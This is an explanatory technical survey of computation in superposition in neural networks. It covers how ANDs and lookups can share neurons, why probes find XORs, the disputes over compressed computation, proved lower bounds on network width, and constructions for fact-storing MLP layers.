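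Each neuron's input weights in the trained network take only two values, typically 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, with no visible pattern in which input gets which. Every neuron therefore has a nonzero weight for every input, whereas most weights in the sparse construction are 0.

To read one pair of inputs, we sort the neurons into four groups by their weights on those inputs, then multiply each group's average activation by its read-off weight. The table uses a bias of 0.05 and ignores the third active input.

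| Weights on the pair | Share of neurons | Neither on | Only first on | Only second on | Both on | Read-off weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −4 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **Reading** | | **0** | **0** | **0** | **1** | |

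The read-off weights follow the same sign rule as in Hänni and colleagues' random layer, so when an AND is false, the contributions to its reading again cancel on average, whichever other inputs are on. In the sparse construction, each additional active feature raises the reading.

The remaining error is random variation between neurons. If we treat the weights in the table as random and apply this read-off to 1,000 neurons with three inputs on, the reading of a true AND is about 1.05, give or take 0.03. The reading of a false AND averages 0, with a typical error of 0.06 if one of its inputs is on and 0.12 if neither is. The error is larger when neither is on because the smallest group has only about 60 neurons to average over. A sparse layer of the same size with p = 0.1 does worse when one input is on: the reading averages 0.2, with a typical variation of 0.13.

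Newgas estimates that the variance of a reading from the dense circuit is of order s²/d, where s is the number of active inputs and d is the number of neurons. The typical error is therefore of order s/√d, so it doubles when the number of active inputs doubles, and halving it takes four times as many neurons. For the sparse construction, the estimated variance is of order s/(√d · log²m), so the dense circuit should be more accurate when s is small compared with √d/log²m.

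These rates depend on approximations that Newgas doesn't prove, and we can infer little from them about the trained networks. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the sparse construction's formula gives p = 0.67, which isn't sparse. At this size, the negative weights probably matter more than the density, because they allow errors to cancel.

Newgas also trained layers with enough neurons for every pair to have its own, and they still learned the dense circuit. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, helps to explain this. Reading an AND off a single neuron with a weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while reading it off n neurons with a weight of 1/n each adds n · (1/n)² = 1/n. The penalty therefore favours spreading each AND across many neurons, even when there are enough neurons to avoid sharing. Adler and colleagues' explanation, that overlapping solutions are more numerous,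 could also apply here.

The circuit needs sparse inputs. With about ten or more active inputs, some networks no longer computed the AND, especially those with no more neurons than inputs. Their output for the AND of x₁ and x₂ was roughly 0.4 · (x₁ + x₂), a purely additive estimate.

When Newgas froze the input weights at random values and trained only the read-off, the read-off weights followed a similar pattern and the loss was worse by only a constant factor. Much of the result therefore comes from having a wide random layer, and training the input weights mainly improves on it. Newgas doesn't expect to find weights with exactly two values outside toy models.

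### Why probes find XORs

The same layer could help explain why probes find the exclusive or (XOR) of arbitrary features in language models. Samuel Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B statements about cities. Half began with "Alice:" and the others with "Bob:", and half contained "not". A probe could tell almost perfectly whether a statement contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not", although the model had no obvious use for this XOR.

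This is a problem for anyone who relies on probes. If we train a probe for "Alice" only on statements without "not", it could pick up either "Alice" or the XOR, because the two match on that data. On statements with "not", they are opposites, so a probe that relied on both equally would be right only half the time, but probes often generalize better than that.

In Newgas's circuit, a different read-off gives the XOR. We add 20/3 times the average activation of each group with one positive and one negative weight, and subtract 40/3 times the average of the group with two negative weights. The result is 1 if exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise.

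Reading a single input takes smaller weights than reading the XOR. When the weights are spread over the neurons in each group, the sum of their squares is about 12 times as large for the XOR as for one input. Most methods of training a probe penalize large weights, so the probe will tend to learn "Alice" and generalize reasonably well. This explains both parts of the puzzle, at least in the toy network.

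But Marks had already run a control that counts against the simplest version of the explanation, that any wide nonlinear network makes XORs readable. After Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, a probe for the XOR got no more than 75 per cent right, which it could do by learning OR instead, since OR and XOR agree in three of the four cases. The control isn't decisive, because the probe had about 2,400 training statements from which to learn weights for 5,120 activations and could have missed a weak signal.

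One reader of the post suggested that trained models compute "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, for instance because the two features compete for the same attention heads. A probe could detect the XOR from this systematic difference. Shuffling would destroy the difference, so this suggestion fits the control result better. The effect may not be universal. Another reader tested a different model on the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and preliminary accuracy was no higher than 75 per cent.

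### The dispute over compressed computation

Newgas's network computes 4,950 ANDs with 1,000 neurons. Newgas calls computing more features than there are neurons "compressed computation" and keeps the term "computation in superposition" for networks whose inputs also overlap. Other researchers use "computation in superposition" for both, so part of the disagreement is about words. But researchers also disagreed about whether the best-known toy model in fact computes more functions than it has neurons.

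Braun and colleagues introduced that model in 2025. It has 50 neurons and is trained to output the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, few of which are active at once. A network without superposition could compute 50 of the outputs exactly and ignore the rest. The trained model had a lower loss than such a network would, which suggested that each of its neurons was helping to compute more than one output.

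Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the improvement to something else. The model stored its inputs in directions that were only nearly at right angles, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons to the output. A little of each input therefore leaked into the outputs for the others. This is equivalent to training the neurons on the target

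y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix of small mixing terms that nobody had intended to include. The neurons lowered the loss by exploiting this linear term. Bhagat and colleagues found that the improvement grew with the size of M and vanished when they removed it.

Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of both papers, later returned to the model with Francisco Ferreira da Silva. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026), they removed the residual connection, which sets M to 0. When trained on the usual squared error (L²), the network again learned half of the outputs and ignored the others. When trained on the fourth power of the error (L⁴), it learned all 100 outputs about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half.

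An invented example shows why the exponent matters. Suppose one input is on with a value of 1. A network that ignores half of the inputs has an error of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. A network that shares its neurons outputs 0.8 instead of 1 and leaks 0.12 into 50 other outputs.

| Network | Sum of squared errors | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores half of the inputs | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average |
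| Shares its neurons | 0.04 + 50 × 0.0144 = 0.76 | 0.0016 + 50 × 0.0002 = 0.01 |

With squared error, the many small leaks add more to the loss than the occasional missing output, but raising the error to the fourth power makes the leaks almost irrelevant. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error evenly over the outputs.

The resulting network resembles Hänni and colleagues' sparse construction more than Newgas's dense circuit. Each input has large positive weights on five to seven neurons, called its codeword, and slightly negative weights on the rest. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. To test whether the choice of neurons identifies an input, the researchers copied one input's activations onto the neurons of another input's codeword. For every pair of codewords of equal length, the strongest output was then the one for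 the second input.

They could rebuild most of the network from a simple description. When they kept the trained codewords but replaced all the weights with a rule that has three adjustable numbers, the loss rose by only 13 per cent. Codewords designed by hand to overlap as little as possible did equally well, so the trained codewords are probably not special. Borobia and colleagues count this network as a case where the linear read-off required by Hänni and colleagues' definition works.

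The result is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but the network doesn't compute ANDs, because each of its outputs depends on only one input. The researchers also call the match with the sparse construction suggestive rather than exact. Training Newgas's network with a loss exponent of 4 would test whether the loss also determines how sparse a circuit for ANDs becomes.

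It is also unclear which exponent is the better guide to language models. They minimize the negative log probability of the correct token, and small leaks into the scores of very unlikely tokens barely increase this loss, which should favour sharing neurons. But when the error in a token's score is large, the loss grows only linearly with the error, more slowly than squared error does.

*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) studied a task closer to what a language model's last layers do. A small ReLU network had to spread probability over a few tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its width. It learned something like a Bloom filter, a data structure that marks several slots for each item in a set and treats an item as present if all its slots are marked. Each token had a sparse binary code over the neurons, the hidden layer approximately combined the codes of the active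 tokens, and the output layer scored each token from that combination. A token's score again depended on whether several neurons were on together, although the task contained no ANDs.

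## Proved limits on the number of ANDs

Hand-built and trained networks show that ANDs can share neurons, but examples can't establish the minimum number of neurons needed. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bound on that number. In their task, someone chooses any M pairs from m features and puts them in order, and the network must output the AND of each pair in that order. Both the input features and the output ANDs are in superposition, so the next layer also receives a narrow vector.

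### Counting the possible lists

The same network design has to work for every list, so only its weights can differ between lists. If two lists had the same weights, the network would give the same outputs for both and be wrong for at least one. The weights therefore need at least as many possible settings as there are lists. Weights stored in B bits have 2^B possible settings, so B must be at least the base-2 logarithm of the number of lists.

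There are P = m(m − 1)/2 pairs of features. With P choices for the first AND, P − 1 for the second and so on, the number of ordered lists is

P · (P − 1) · … · (P − M + 1)

This is at least M!, the number of ways to order M given pairs, and

log₂ M! ≈ M log₂ M − 1.44M

The weights must therefore hold at least on the order of M log M bits.

Adler and Shavit convert their lower bound on bits into a lower bound on neurons by assuming a fixed number of layers, each with d inputs and d neurons, and a fixed number of bits per weight. Such a network has on the order of d² weights, so to compute M ANDs, d must be at least on the order of √(M log M). Equivalently, the network can compute at most on the order of d²/log d ANDs.

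There are about 2^189,000 ordered lists of 10,000 ANDs of 1,000 features, so a design that can handle every list needs weights that hold about 189,000 bits. At 8 bits per weight, it needs at least about 23,600 weights, whatever its activation function. A single square matrix with 154 neurons has about that many.

The proof also works if the network may be wrong on up to a fraction ε of inputs, where ε is less than ½. As in Newgas's task, always outputting 0 would score well on random inputs, so Adler and Shavit use only M test inputs, one for each pair in the list. They keep only lists that differ from one another on more than a fraction 2ε of these inputs. Even with the permitted mistakes, a network's outputs then match the list it was built for on more test inputs than any other list, as in an error-correcting code. At least ((1 − 2ε)M)! lists remain, so the number of bits is still on the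 order of M log M.

The same count limits the number of ANDs in a real layer. An MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has about 4.7 million weights. At 8 bits each, they could specify an ordered list of at most about 1.9 million ANDs.

This bound doesn't depend on random directions or on how many features are active, since two are enough for the proof. But it assumes that any list is possible. If the useful conjunctions in a language follow patterns, a model can store them in fewer bits. Adler and Shavit suggest extending the bound to language models by proving that training on differently shuffled versions of a text produces different functions, but they don't give a proof.

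### Why the universal AND needs fewer neurons

Hänni and colleagues' universal AND seems to contradict this result. Its width grows more slowly than any power of m, but for M = m(m − 1)/2 the bound requires a width that grows slightly faster than m.

The difference is that the universal AND is one fixed function. It includes every pair of features, so the weights don't have to encode which pairs to compute. The table gives the minimum number of bits for 1,000 features.

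| Task | Bits |
|---|---|
| Any 10,000 ANDs in any prescribed order | 189,000 |
| Any 10,000 ANDs, order irrelevant | 71,000 |
| All 499,500 ANDs in any prescribed order | 8.7 million |
| All 499,500 ANDs, order irrelevant | 0 |

The last row is the universal AND. Its input weights can be random, and a short program could generate them from a seed.

When a later layer uses particular ANDs, the weights have to specify which ones. In Hänni and colleagues' definition, each AND has its own read-off vector of d weights, so M ANDs have M · d read-off weights. These weights can record which ANDs the next layer uses and in what order, but they don't count towards the number of neurons. Adler and Shavit require the results to be in a narrow vector again, so the same information has to fit into matrices with d² weights.

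Much of the bound in the first row comes from the order of the list. If the order doesn't matter and the list contains at most half of all pairs, Adler and Shavit can prove only that a network that makes mistakes on less than an eighth of the inputs needs on the order of M bits in its weights, which corresponds to √M neurons.

### Storing features takes far less room

Representing M features without computing anything takes only about log M neurons if few are active at once. Suppose we give each feature a random direction in n dimensions, with entries of 1/√n or −1/√n. The chance that two of these directions overlap by more than ¼ is at most 2e^(−n/32), which shrinks exponentially as n grows. A million features form 500 billion pairs, and about 900 dimensions are enough to expect no overlap above ¼. If two features are active, the dot product with a feature's direction is then at least 0.75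 for an active feature and at most 0.5 for an inactive one.

A vector with 1,800 dimensions can store a trillion features. The bound for computing M ANDs, √(M log₂ M), rises from about 4,500 for a million ANDs to 6.3 million for a trillion, ignoring constant factors. Adler and Shavit call this an exponential gap. It exists because almost any set of directions can store features, but a network that computes a chosen list of ANDs needs parameters that specify the list. A vector can therefore hold many more features than the layer before it could have computed.

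The width needed to store features also depends on how later layers read the vector. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the width must grow nearly with the square of the number of active features if one linear map is to recover every combination of them. A width roughly proportional to the number of active features is enough if an algorithm searches for the few features that could have produced the vector. An MLP layer doesn't run such a search, so this smaller width may be too optimistic for a transformer.

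### A channel for each AND

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that nearly reach their lower bound, with on the order of √M · log M neurons and a fixed number of layers. The construction is simplest when each feature belongs to only one AND:

1. Assign each feature a random set of about log M neurons. At each neuron, the input vector counts how many active features have that neuron in their set.
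2. Read each feature by averaging over its set.
3. Assign each AND a new random set of neurons, called its output channel, and send both of its features there. With a bias of −1, each neuron in the channel acts as an AND gate.
4. Read each AND by averaging over its channel.
5. Write each AND to another random set of neurons for the next layer, and use ReLU steps to remove the remaining interference.

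Steps 2 and 4 produce lists of m and M numbers, which are too long for d neurons to hold. But these steps are linear, as are the steps that send the features to channels and write out the ANDs. The designer can multiply their matrices together in advance, so the finished network contains only d × d matrices and never holds the long lists.

The last step restores the values to exactly 0 and 1, so later layers can compute further ANDs without accumulating errors. This step relies on features being either on or off, because rounding a feature to 0 or 1 would destroy any information in its strength.

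In Hänni and colleagues' sparse construction, each feature has a reusable set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call an input channel. The shared positive weights that Adler and colleagues found in small trained networks are output channels.

### Features that belong to many ANDs

The best kind of channel depends on what Adler and Shavit call feature influence, the number of outputs a feature can affect. For a list of ANDs, this is the number of ANDs that include the feature.

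A feature in f ANDs has to reach f output channels, or about f · log M neurons. With √M · log M neurons in total, two such features overlap by chance in about

(f · log M)² / (√M · log M) = f² · log M / √M

neurons. When f reaches M^(1/4), the accidental overlap is as large as a whole channel, and beyond that it causes more interference in other ANDs than the network can remove. For a million ANDs, this limit is about 32. "Michael" combines with far more than 32 surnames, but a rare first name may stay below the limit.

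For pairs in which both features exceed the limit, the construction uses input channels. This works because few features can exceed the limit. A million ANDs have two million inputs in total, so at most about 63,000 features can each appear in 32 or more ANDs.

Pairs with one feature above the limit and one below need the two methods combined. Features in more than √M ANDs (1,000 in this example) need another safeguard, because two of them together would activate a large share of the neurons. An extra neuron detects when two such features are on and switches off this part of the network.

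Adler and Shavit say that low influence reflects most real-world cases, but don't measure it in a trained model. The assumption that at most two features are active is a bigger problem. Their method for s active features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor on the order of s · 2^s · log m. For s = 20, s · 2^s is already about 21 million, so the construction can't give a realistic estimate for a language model.

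Some limit on the number of active features is probably unavoidable. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams pointed out that if a single layer could compute M ANDs with far fewer than M/log M neurons and no such limit, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false. This is a standard conjecture about how fast a computer can search for two vectors at right angles.

### How wide the stored vector must be

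Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a different limit in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*. They give every AND its own threshold unit, so neurons are not scarce, and calculate how many dimensions D the vector needs for every unit to give the correct output.

Each of the m features has a random direction with normally distributed entries and a length close to 1. A random set of s features is on, and the stored vector is the sum of their directions. The unit for a pair of features adds the vector's dot products with their two directions. Without interference, this sum would equal the number of features in the pair that are on. With a bias of −1.5, the unit outputs 1 if the sum is above 1.5 and 0 otherwise.

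Interference adds a roughly normal error to each dot product, with a standard deviation of

σ = √(s/D)

With s = 20 and m = 1,000,000, 190 pairs are true ANDs, about 20 million have one feature on, and 500 billion have neither. The pairs with one feature on determine the required width at this bias, because there are many of them and an error of 0.5 is enough to turn one into a false AND.

Li and colleagues consider two requirements. The first is that the expected number of wrong outputs per input approaches 0. The second, which they call reliability, is that the probability of no wrong outputs approaches 1. The first implies the second, but the second can hold without the first if a few inputs produce a huge number of errors.

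The formulas use approximate values for the largest error among the active features and among the inactive ones, both in units of σ:

- λ₁ = √(2 ln s) = 2.45
- λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − s)) = 5.26

Reliability depends on the worst pair with one feature on, which combines the largest active error with the largest inactive error. Its total error is (λ₁ + λ₀)σ = 7.70σ. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives D = 4s(λ₁ + λ₀)², or about 4,750 dimensions.

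The expected number of units that fail is the sum of their separate error probabilities, whether or not they fail together, so the calculation treats the 20 million pairs as if their errors were independent. The sum of two readings has a standard deviation of √2 · σ, and the largest of 20 million such errors is about √2 · √(λ₁² + λ₀²) · σ = 8.20σ. The vector now needs about 5,380 dimensions.

| Requirement | Bias of −1.5 | Best bias |
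|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors near 0 | 8s(λ₁² + λ₀²) = 5,380 | 2s(√2 · λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² = 3,430 |
| Probably no errors at all | 4s(λ₁ + λ₀)² = 4,750 | s(3λ₁ + λ₀)² = 3,175 |

### Why errors come in clusters

The two requirements differ because the pairs share features. If the errors were independent, a total of 8.20 would most likely come from an error of 4.1 in each reading. Only 20 features are active, so one of them has an error above 4.1 in only about one input in 2,400. When this happens, about 20 of the million inactive features also have errors above 4.1, and the active feature forms a false AND with each of them. These rare inputs raise the expected number of false ANDs even though nearly all other inputs have none.

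In the paper's geometric picture, independent pairs of errors fill a disc, or a ball in higher dimensions. Pairs built from shared readings fill only a rectangle inside the disc, or a box inside the ball. If no feature belonged to more than one AND, there would be no such clusters, and both requirements would lead to the same width.

A sample average can completely miss rare failures. In one simulation with 1,024 active features, 4,096 random inputs produced no errors, although the exact expected number of errors was 2.8 × 10¹⁹. That simulation used an unrealistically large number of possible features (1,024⁶⁴).

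Averaging over outputs can mislead in the opposite direction. In another case with 1,024 active features, 85 per cent of inputs had at least one error, but less than one output in 10²¹ was wrong. In nearly all the pairs, neither feature was on, which made those outputs very easy to get right.

### Moving the bias

A bias of −1.5 leaves the same margin of 0.5 for true and false ANDs, although the false ones need more room. The worst true AND combines two active features with large negative errors, so it needs a margin of only about 2λ₁ = 4.90, compared with 7.70 for the false ANDs. The two margins add up to 1, so the best choice divides that 1 in proportion to the two needs. Then

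(7.70 + 4.90) · σ = 1

which gives the table's 3,175 dimensions. The best bias is about −1.61. Applying the same division to the expected count, with 8.20 in place of 7.70, gives 3,430.

This small change greatly reduced errors in the paper's simulations. With 1,024 active features and 1,024⁴ possible ones, the adjusted bias gave no errors on 3,984 of 4,096 inputs, while a bias of −1.5 succeeded on only two at the same width.

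The numbers for s = 20 are approximate because the formulas are exact only in the limit of large s. A more precise version puts the transition to reliability near 3,275 dimensions at a bias of −1.5 and near 1,877 at the best bias. Safe widths are larger than these, since in simulations with 1,024 active features, only about 30 and 15 per cent of inputs, respectively, were free of errors at the corresponding transition points.

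Li and colleagues also give simpler limits of 16, 8, 4 and 2 times s · ln m, which apply when m is so large that ln s is negligible beside ln m. In this example, the smallest would be only 553 dimensions, so these simpler limits are a poor guide to realistic sizes.

A network could use a narrower vector if it first recovered the individual features and then computed the ANDs from clean values of 0 and 1. Recovering the features takes s(λ₁ + λ₀)² dimensions, or about 1,190. This step only has to separate the weakest active reading from the strongest inactive one, and it doesn't add the errors of two readings. But the method requires a threshold unit for each of the million features before the network can compute any ANDs.

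### How real activations differ

The widths in the table are within the range of real models, whose vectors can have thousands or tens of thousands of dimensions. But several of the assumptions make the task easier than it would be in a transformer.

The first is that the vector contains only the 20 active features. If it also contains 60 active features that these units don't read, the variance of the interference is four times as large and all four widths quadruple, with the smallest becoming 12,700. The best bias changes too, so a fixed bias can't be optimal if the number of active features varies between inputs.

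Features that vary in strength cause a problem even without interference. Suppose an active feature can have any value from 0.5 to 1.5. Two active features can sum to as little as 1, while a single one can reach 1.5, so no bias can separate every true AND from every false one.

The calculation also assumes that the active features are a random set. In text, related features occur together, and their directions may be similar. With 3,175 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.018. A pair with one feature on has 39 such overlaps with the active features. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.11. If all are positive, they add up to 0.69, which exceeds the margin of 0.61 for a false AND. Li and colleagues prove that, with a bias of −1.5 and far more possible features than active ones, a vector needs on the order of s² · ln m dimensions to handle every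 possible set of active features.

Training might instead arrange the directions so that features that occur together interfere less. No one has tested this directly for ANDs, but Borobia and colleagues compared random directions with learned ones from 40 released matrices, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the output weights of a language model's MLP layers. Even with the best linear read-off for each matrix, the average squared interference for learned directions was 0.6 to 20 per cent above the theoretical minimum, whereas for random directions it was within 0.05 per cent of the minimum.

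Interference that is 20 per cent greater would require about 20 per cent more dimensions if it otherwise behaved as in the random model. The effect on reliability could be larger, because reliability depends on the worst readings. In all 40 matrices, once enough features were active, there was at least one feature that no linear read-off with a threshold was guaranteed to recover. This happened with 4 to 40 fewer active features than it did for random directions. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur on real text.

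The thresholds also depend on storing features as a sum of directions. Li and colleagues describe a code that needs only 2s numbers. It assigns each feature a whole number and stores the coefficients of the polynomial

p(y) = product of (y − l)² over all active features l

This polynomial is 0 at each active feature's number and at least 1 at every other feature's number. A threshold unit for features i and j can therefore compute p(i) + p(j) as a weighted sum of the coefficients and check whether the result is below ½. For 20 active features, 40 coefficients are enough to read every AND exactly. But with features numbered up to a million, a coefficient can be as large as 10²⁴⁰, so even a tiny relative error would ruin the result.

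## How many two-token lookups an MLP can store

An AND is useful to a language model only if the model uses it, for example to raise the scores of particular next tokens. A practical measure of an MLP layer's capacity is therefore how many entries it can store from a table that maps token pairs to next tokens.

The exact solution uses one AND gate per pair of tokens. Svete and Cotterell used it in 2024 to prove that a transformer can represent any n-gram language model, which predicts the next token from only the previous n − 1 tokens. For n = 3, attention brings the previous two tokens together, and the gate for that pair turns on. The gate's output weights contain the log probability of every possible next token. Only one gate is on at a time, so the gates' outputs don't interfere with each other.

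GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens gives 2.5 billion pairs, so using one neuron per pair would take 2.5 billion neurons and 127 trillion output weights. This is wasteful even for a short list of pairs. Each neuron in GPT-2 Small has 768 input weights and 768 output weights. Specifying one token takes log₂ 50,257 = 15.6 bits, so a neuron that stores a single lookup uses about 100 weights per bit. At one lookup per neuron, a layer would store only 3,072 lookups.

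### Memorizing a random table

Experiments published in July 2026 measured how many lookups small networks can learn. The experimenters drew random ordered pairs of tokens and assigned each label to the same number of pairs, so the table had no pattern and the network could only memorize it. A network counted as having learned the table if it gave the correct label the highest score for every pair. They searched for the largest table that at least one of 11 networks, each with a different random start, could learn.

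The experiments used a one-layer transformer in which each part could be switched on or off. The main comparison had 32 input tokens, 16 labels, 16 neurons and vectors of 16 numbers. The 32 tokens form 1,024 possible ordered pairs.

Adding the MLP increased the largest table by 60 to 373 per cent, depending on the other parts, a much larger effect than any other part had. With neither an MLP nor normalization, the largest table the network learned had 208 facts. The four-name proof probably explains this limit, since an additive network can't learn a table in which two pairs have label A and the two swapped pairs have label B. A random table of 208 facts contains one or two such conflicts on average, while a table of 100 facts usually contains none. The experiments all added facts in the same random order, so every additive network would reach the same first conflict.

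The network also needs to combine the two tokens. The experimenters tried ordinary attention, attention with fixed equal weights, and no attention, where each position has its own embedding table and the network adds the two vectors. The version without attention usually did best and ordinary attention did worst. Ordinary attention can do everything fixed attention can, so its lower score must come from difficulties in training. The experimenters concluded that attention probably contributes little here beyond adding the two tokens' vectors. Google DeepMind's effective model for athletes' names also starts from such a sum.

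These maximums depend on what training can find, and a network may be able to store more. One combination, with ReLU and normalization but no biases and no residual connection around the MLP, did almost as badly as a network without an MLP. When a reader copied in the weights of a network trained without normalization, this combination got all 672 facts in that network's table right, though training it directly had never got beyond 504.

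Without normalization, the same reader's networks learned up to 832 facts. A random table of that size contains about 380 conflicts of the kind that stops an additive network. Merging matrices that directly follow each other leaves two 32 × 16 input tables and a 16 × 16 output matrix, or 1,280 weights in total. Each label takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so the network stores 3,328 bits, or 2.6 bits per weight.

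When scaled up, a full one-layer transformer and the stripped-down network with only embeddings, ReLU neurons and an output matrix learned a similar number of facts, and the number grew roughly with the square of the width. One would expect this if each weight stores a fixed amount of information, because the number of weights also grows with the square of the width.

### Labels marked by silent neurons

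To test how well they understood this kind of storage, the experimenters tried to set the weights without gradient descent. In their construction, each label is assigned a set of neurons that are all inactive when that label is correct. Each neuron has a weight of −1 to the score of every label whose set includes it. The correct label's score is therefore 0, and any active neuron in a wrong label's set pushes that label's score below 0.

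It is easier to check that neurons are inactive than that they are active, because a ReLU turns every negative sum into exactly 0. Active neurons can have different values, so a wrong label with a few very active neurons could score higher than a correct label whose neurons are all weakly active.

The input weights for each neuron follow four steps:

1. List all the facts whose labels use the neuron.
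2. Give a weight of −1 to the first tokens that occur most often in the list, and do the same for the second tokens.
3. If neither token of a listed fact has a weight of −1, give both a weight of 0.
4. Give every other token a weight of 1.

Every listed fact now has a sum of at most 0, so the neuron is inactive on it. The many weights of 1 make the neuron active on as many other facts as possible.

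In an invented table, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, while Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan play chess. "Basketball" uses neurons 1 and 2, and "chess" uses neurons 3 and 4. Neuron 1 has weights of 1 on "Michael" and "Duncan" and −1 on "Tim" and "Jordan", and neuron 2 has the opposite weights. Neuron 3 has weights of 1 on "Michael" and "Jordan" and −1 on "Tim" and "Duncan", and neuron 4 has the opposite weights.

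| Name | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Basketball score | Chess score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Michael Duncan | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

"Basketball" needs both its neurons. The four-name proof shows that a neuron that is inactive for both basketball players can be active for at most one of the chess players.

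With many labels, each neuron belongs to several sets, though no two labels have the same set. Errors occur when all of a wrong label's neurons are silent. Suppose each neuron in a wrong label's set is active half the time, independently of the others. With ten neurons per label, all of a given wrong label's neurons are silent on about one fact in 1,000, so with 100 labels, about one fact in ten has a wrong label tied with the correct one. Larger sets would make each such tie less likely, but every neuron would then have to be silent on more facts. The experimenters therefore tried many set sizes and kept the best.

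At 90 per cent accuracy, the number of facts the hand-coded network can store grows with width almost as fast as in trained networks, but is about 9.7 times smaller. At 100 per cent accuracy, the hand-coded network falls further behind as width increases, and the gap is a factor of about 27 at one of the sizes tested. Keeping the hand-coded input weights and training only the output weights reduces the gap to a factor of about 3.5 at both levels of accuracy. This hybrid also stores many more facts than a network with random input weights and trained output weights, so the four steps produce useful neurons.

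The trained networks seem to work differently. They mark labels with patterns of active neurons rather than silent ones. Their input weights cluster around three values when the table is small enough for the hand-coded network to store, but spread out when the trained networks store as many facts as they can. The hand-coded construction is therefore better evidence that neurons can share lookups than of how gradient descent arranges them. One of the experimenters later reported that AI agents had found hand-coded weights that seemed to match the trained networks, but had not yet verified the match.

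### One neuron for each first token

A layer with at least one more neuron than there are tokens can store the entire table. In the July 2026 experiments, each first token has its own selector neuron. A first token sends 0 to its own selector and a large negative number to all the others, which switches them off. Each second token sends each selector the label number for the pair it forms with that selector's first token.

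Suppose that the labels are numbered from 1 to 3, that "Michael Jordan" has label 2 and that "Tim Jordan" has label 3. "Jordan" sends 2 to the Michael neuron and 3 to the Tim neuron. "Michael" sends −10 to the Tim neuron, so the Michael neuron outputs 2 and the Tim neuron outputs ReLU(3 − 10) = 0. If z is the number that gets through, the score of label k is

2kz − k²

where an extra neuron that is always on supplies the −k². With z = 2, the three labels score 3, 4 and 3, so label 2 wins. The highest score always belongs to the label whose number is closest to z.

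This requires 50,258 neurons for GPT-2's vocabulary, about 16 times as many as a layer of GPT-2 Small has. Each second token also needs its own independent weight to every selector, but in GPT-2 Small all of a token's effects on the neurons come from a vector of 768 numbers. One activation also has to distinguish 50,257 labels, so a single weight must hold all 15.6 bits. The experimenters doubt that training would find such a solution. As a reader pointed out, the trick still works in a narrower layer, but only for first tokens that have their own selector.

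*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea for gated layers. In its simplest example, the input has a 1 for the first token and a −1 for the second. Each gated neuron has one set of weights that detects a particular first token and another that stores a number for every possible second token. The neuron multiplies the results from the two sets to get the number for that pair. With n possible tokens, n neurons can return a chosen number for each of the n(n − 1) pairs of different tokens.

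To return a token instead of a number, Dugan and colleagues give each possible answer a code of several numbers. An encoder outputs the code, and a linear decoder turns it into a vector that gives the correct token the highest score. The code's length only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, as long as the answers' vectors are reasonably distinct. When the inputs are general vectors, they choose the gates at random and solve a system of linear equations for the other weights. For each number in the code, the equations have a solution if there are at least as many of these weights as facts.

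### Adding facts to one matrix

An older approach, the associative memory, stores all the facts in the same weights. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) starts with a single matrix, the sum of u·eᵀ over all the facts, where e is a key vector for a fact's input and u is a vector for its answer. Multiplying the matrix by a fact's key returns that fact's answer vector plus interference from every other fact.

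If the vectors are random and have D dimensions, each of the other facts adds an error of about 1/D to a token's score, with a random sign. For N facts, these errors add up to about √N/D, while the correct answer's score is about 1. With D = 768, the total error is 0.13 for 10,000 facts and 0.41 for 100,000, which is large enough for some of the thousands of wrong answers to outscore the correct one. Nichani and colleagues prove that the number of facts can grow nearly in proportion to the D² weights, provided that every fact has a different answer.

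A single matrix can't store arbitrary lookups from the sum of two tokens, because its output for the sum is just the sum of its outputs for each token. The table shows the problem and a solution. Each key is the sum of the two names' vectors, scaled to length 1, and the memory stores "basketball" for the two real players. A full name's score for "basketball" is the sum of its key's overlaps with the two stored keys.

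| Name | Overlap with Michael Jordan | Overlap with Tim Duncan | Sum of overlaps | Sum of squared overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| Tim Jordan | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |

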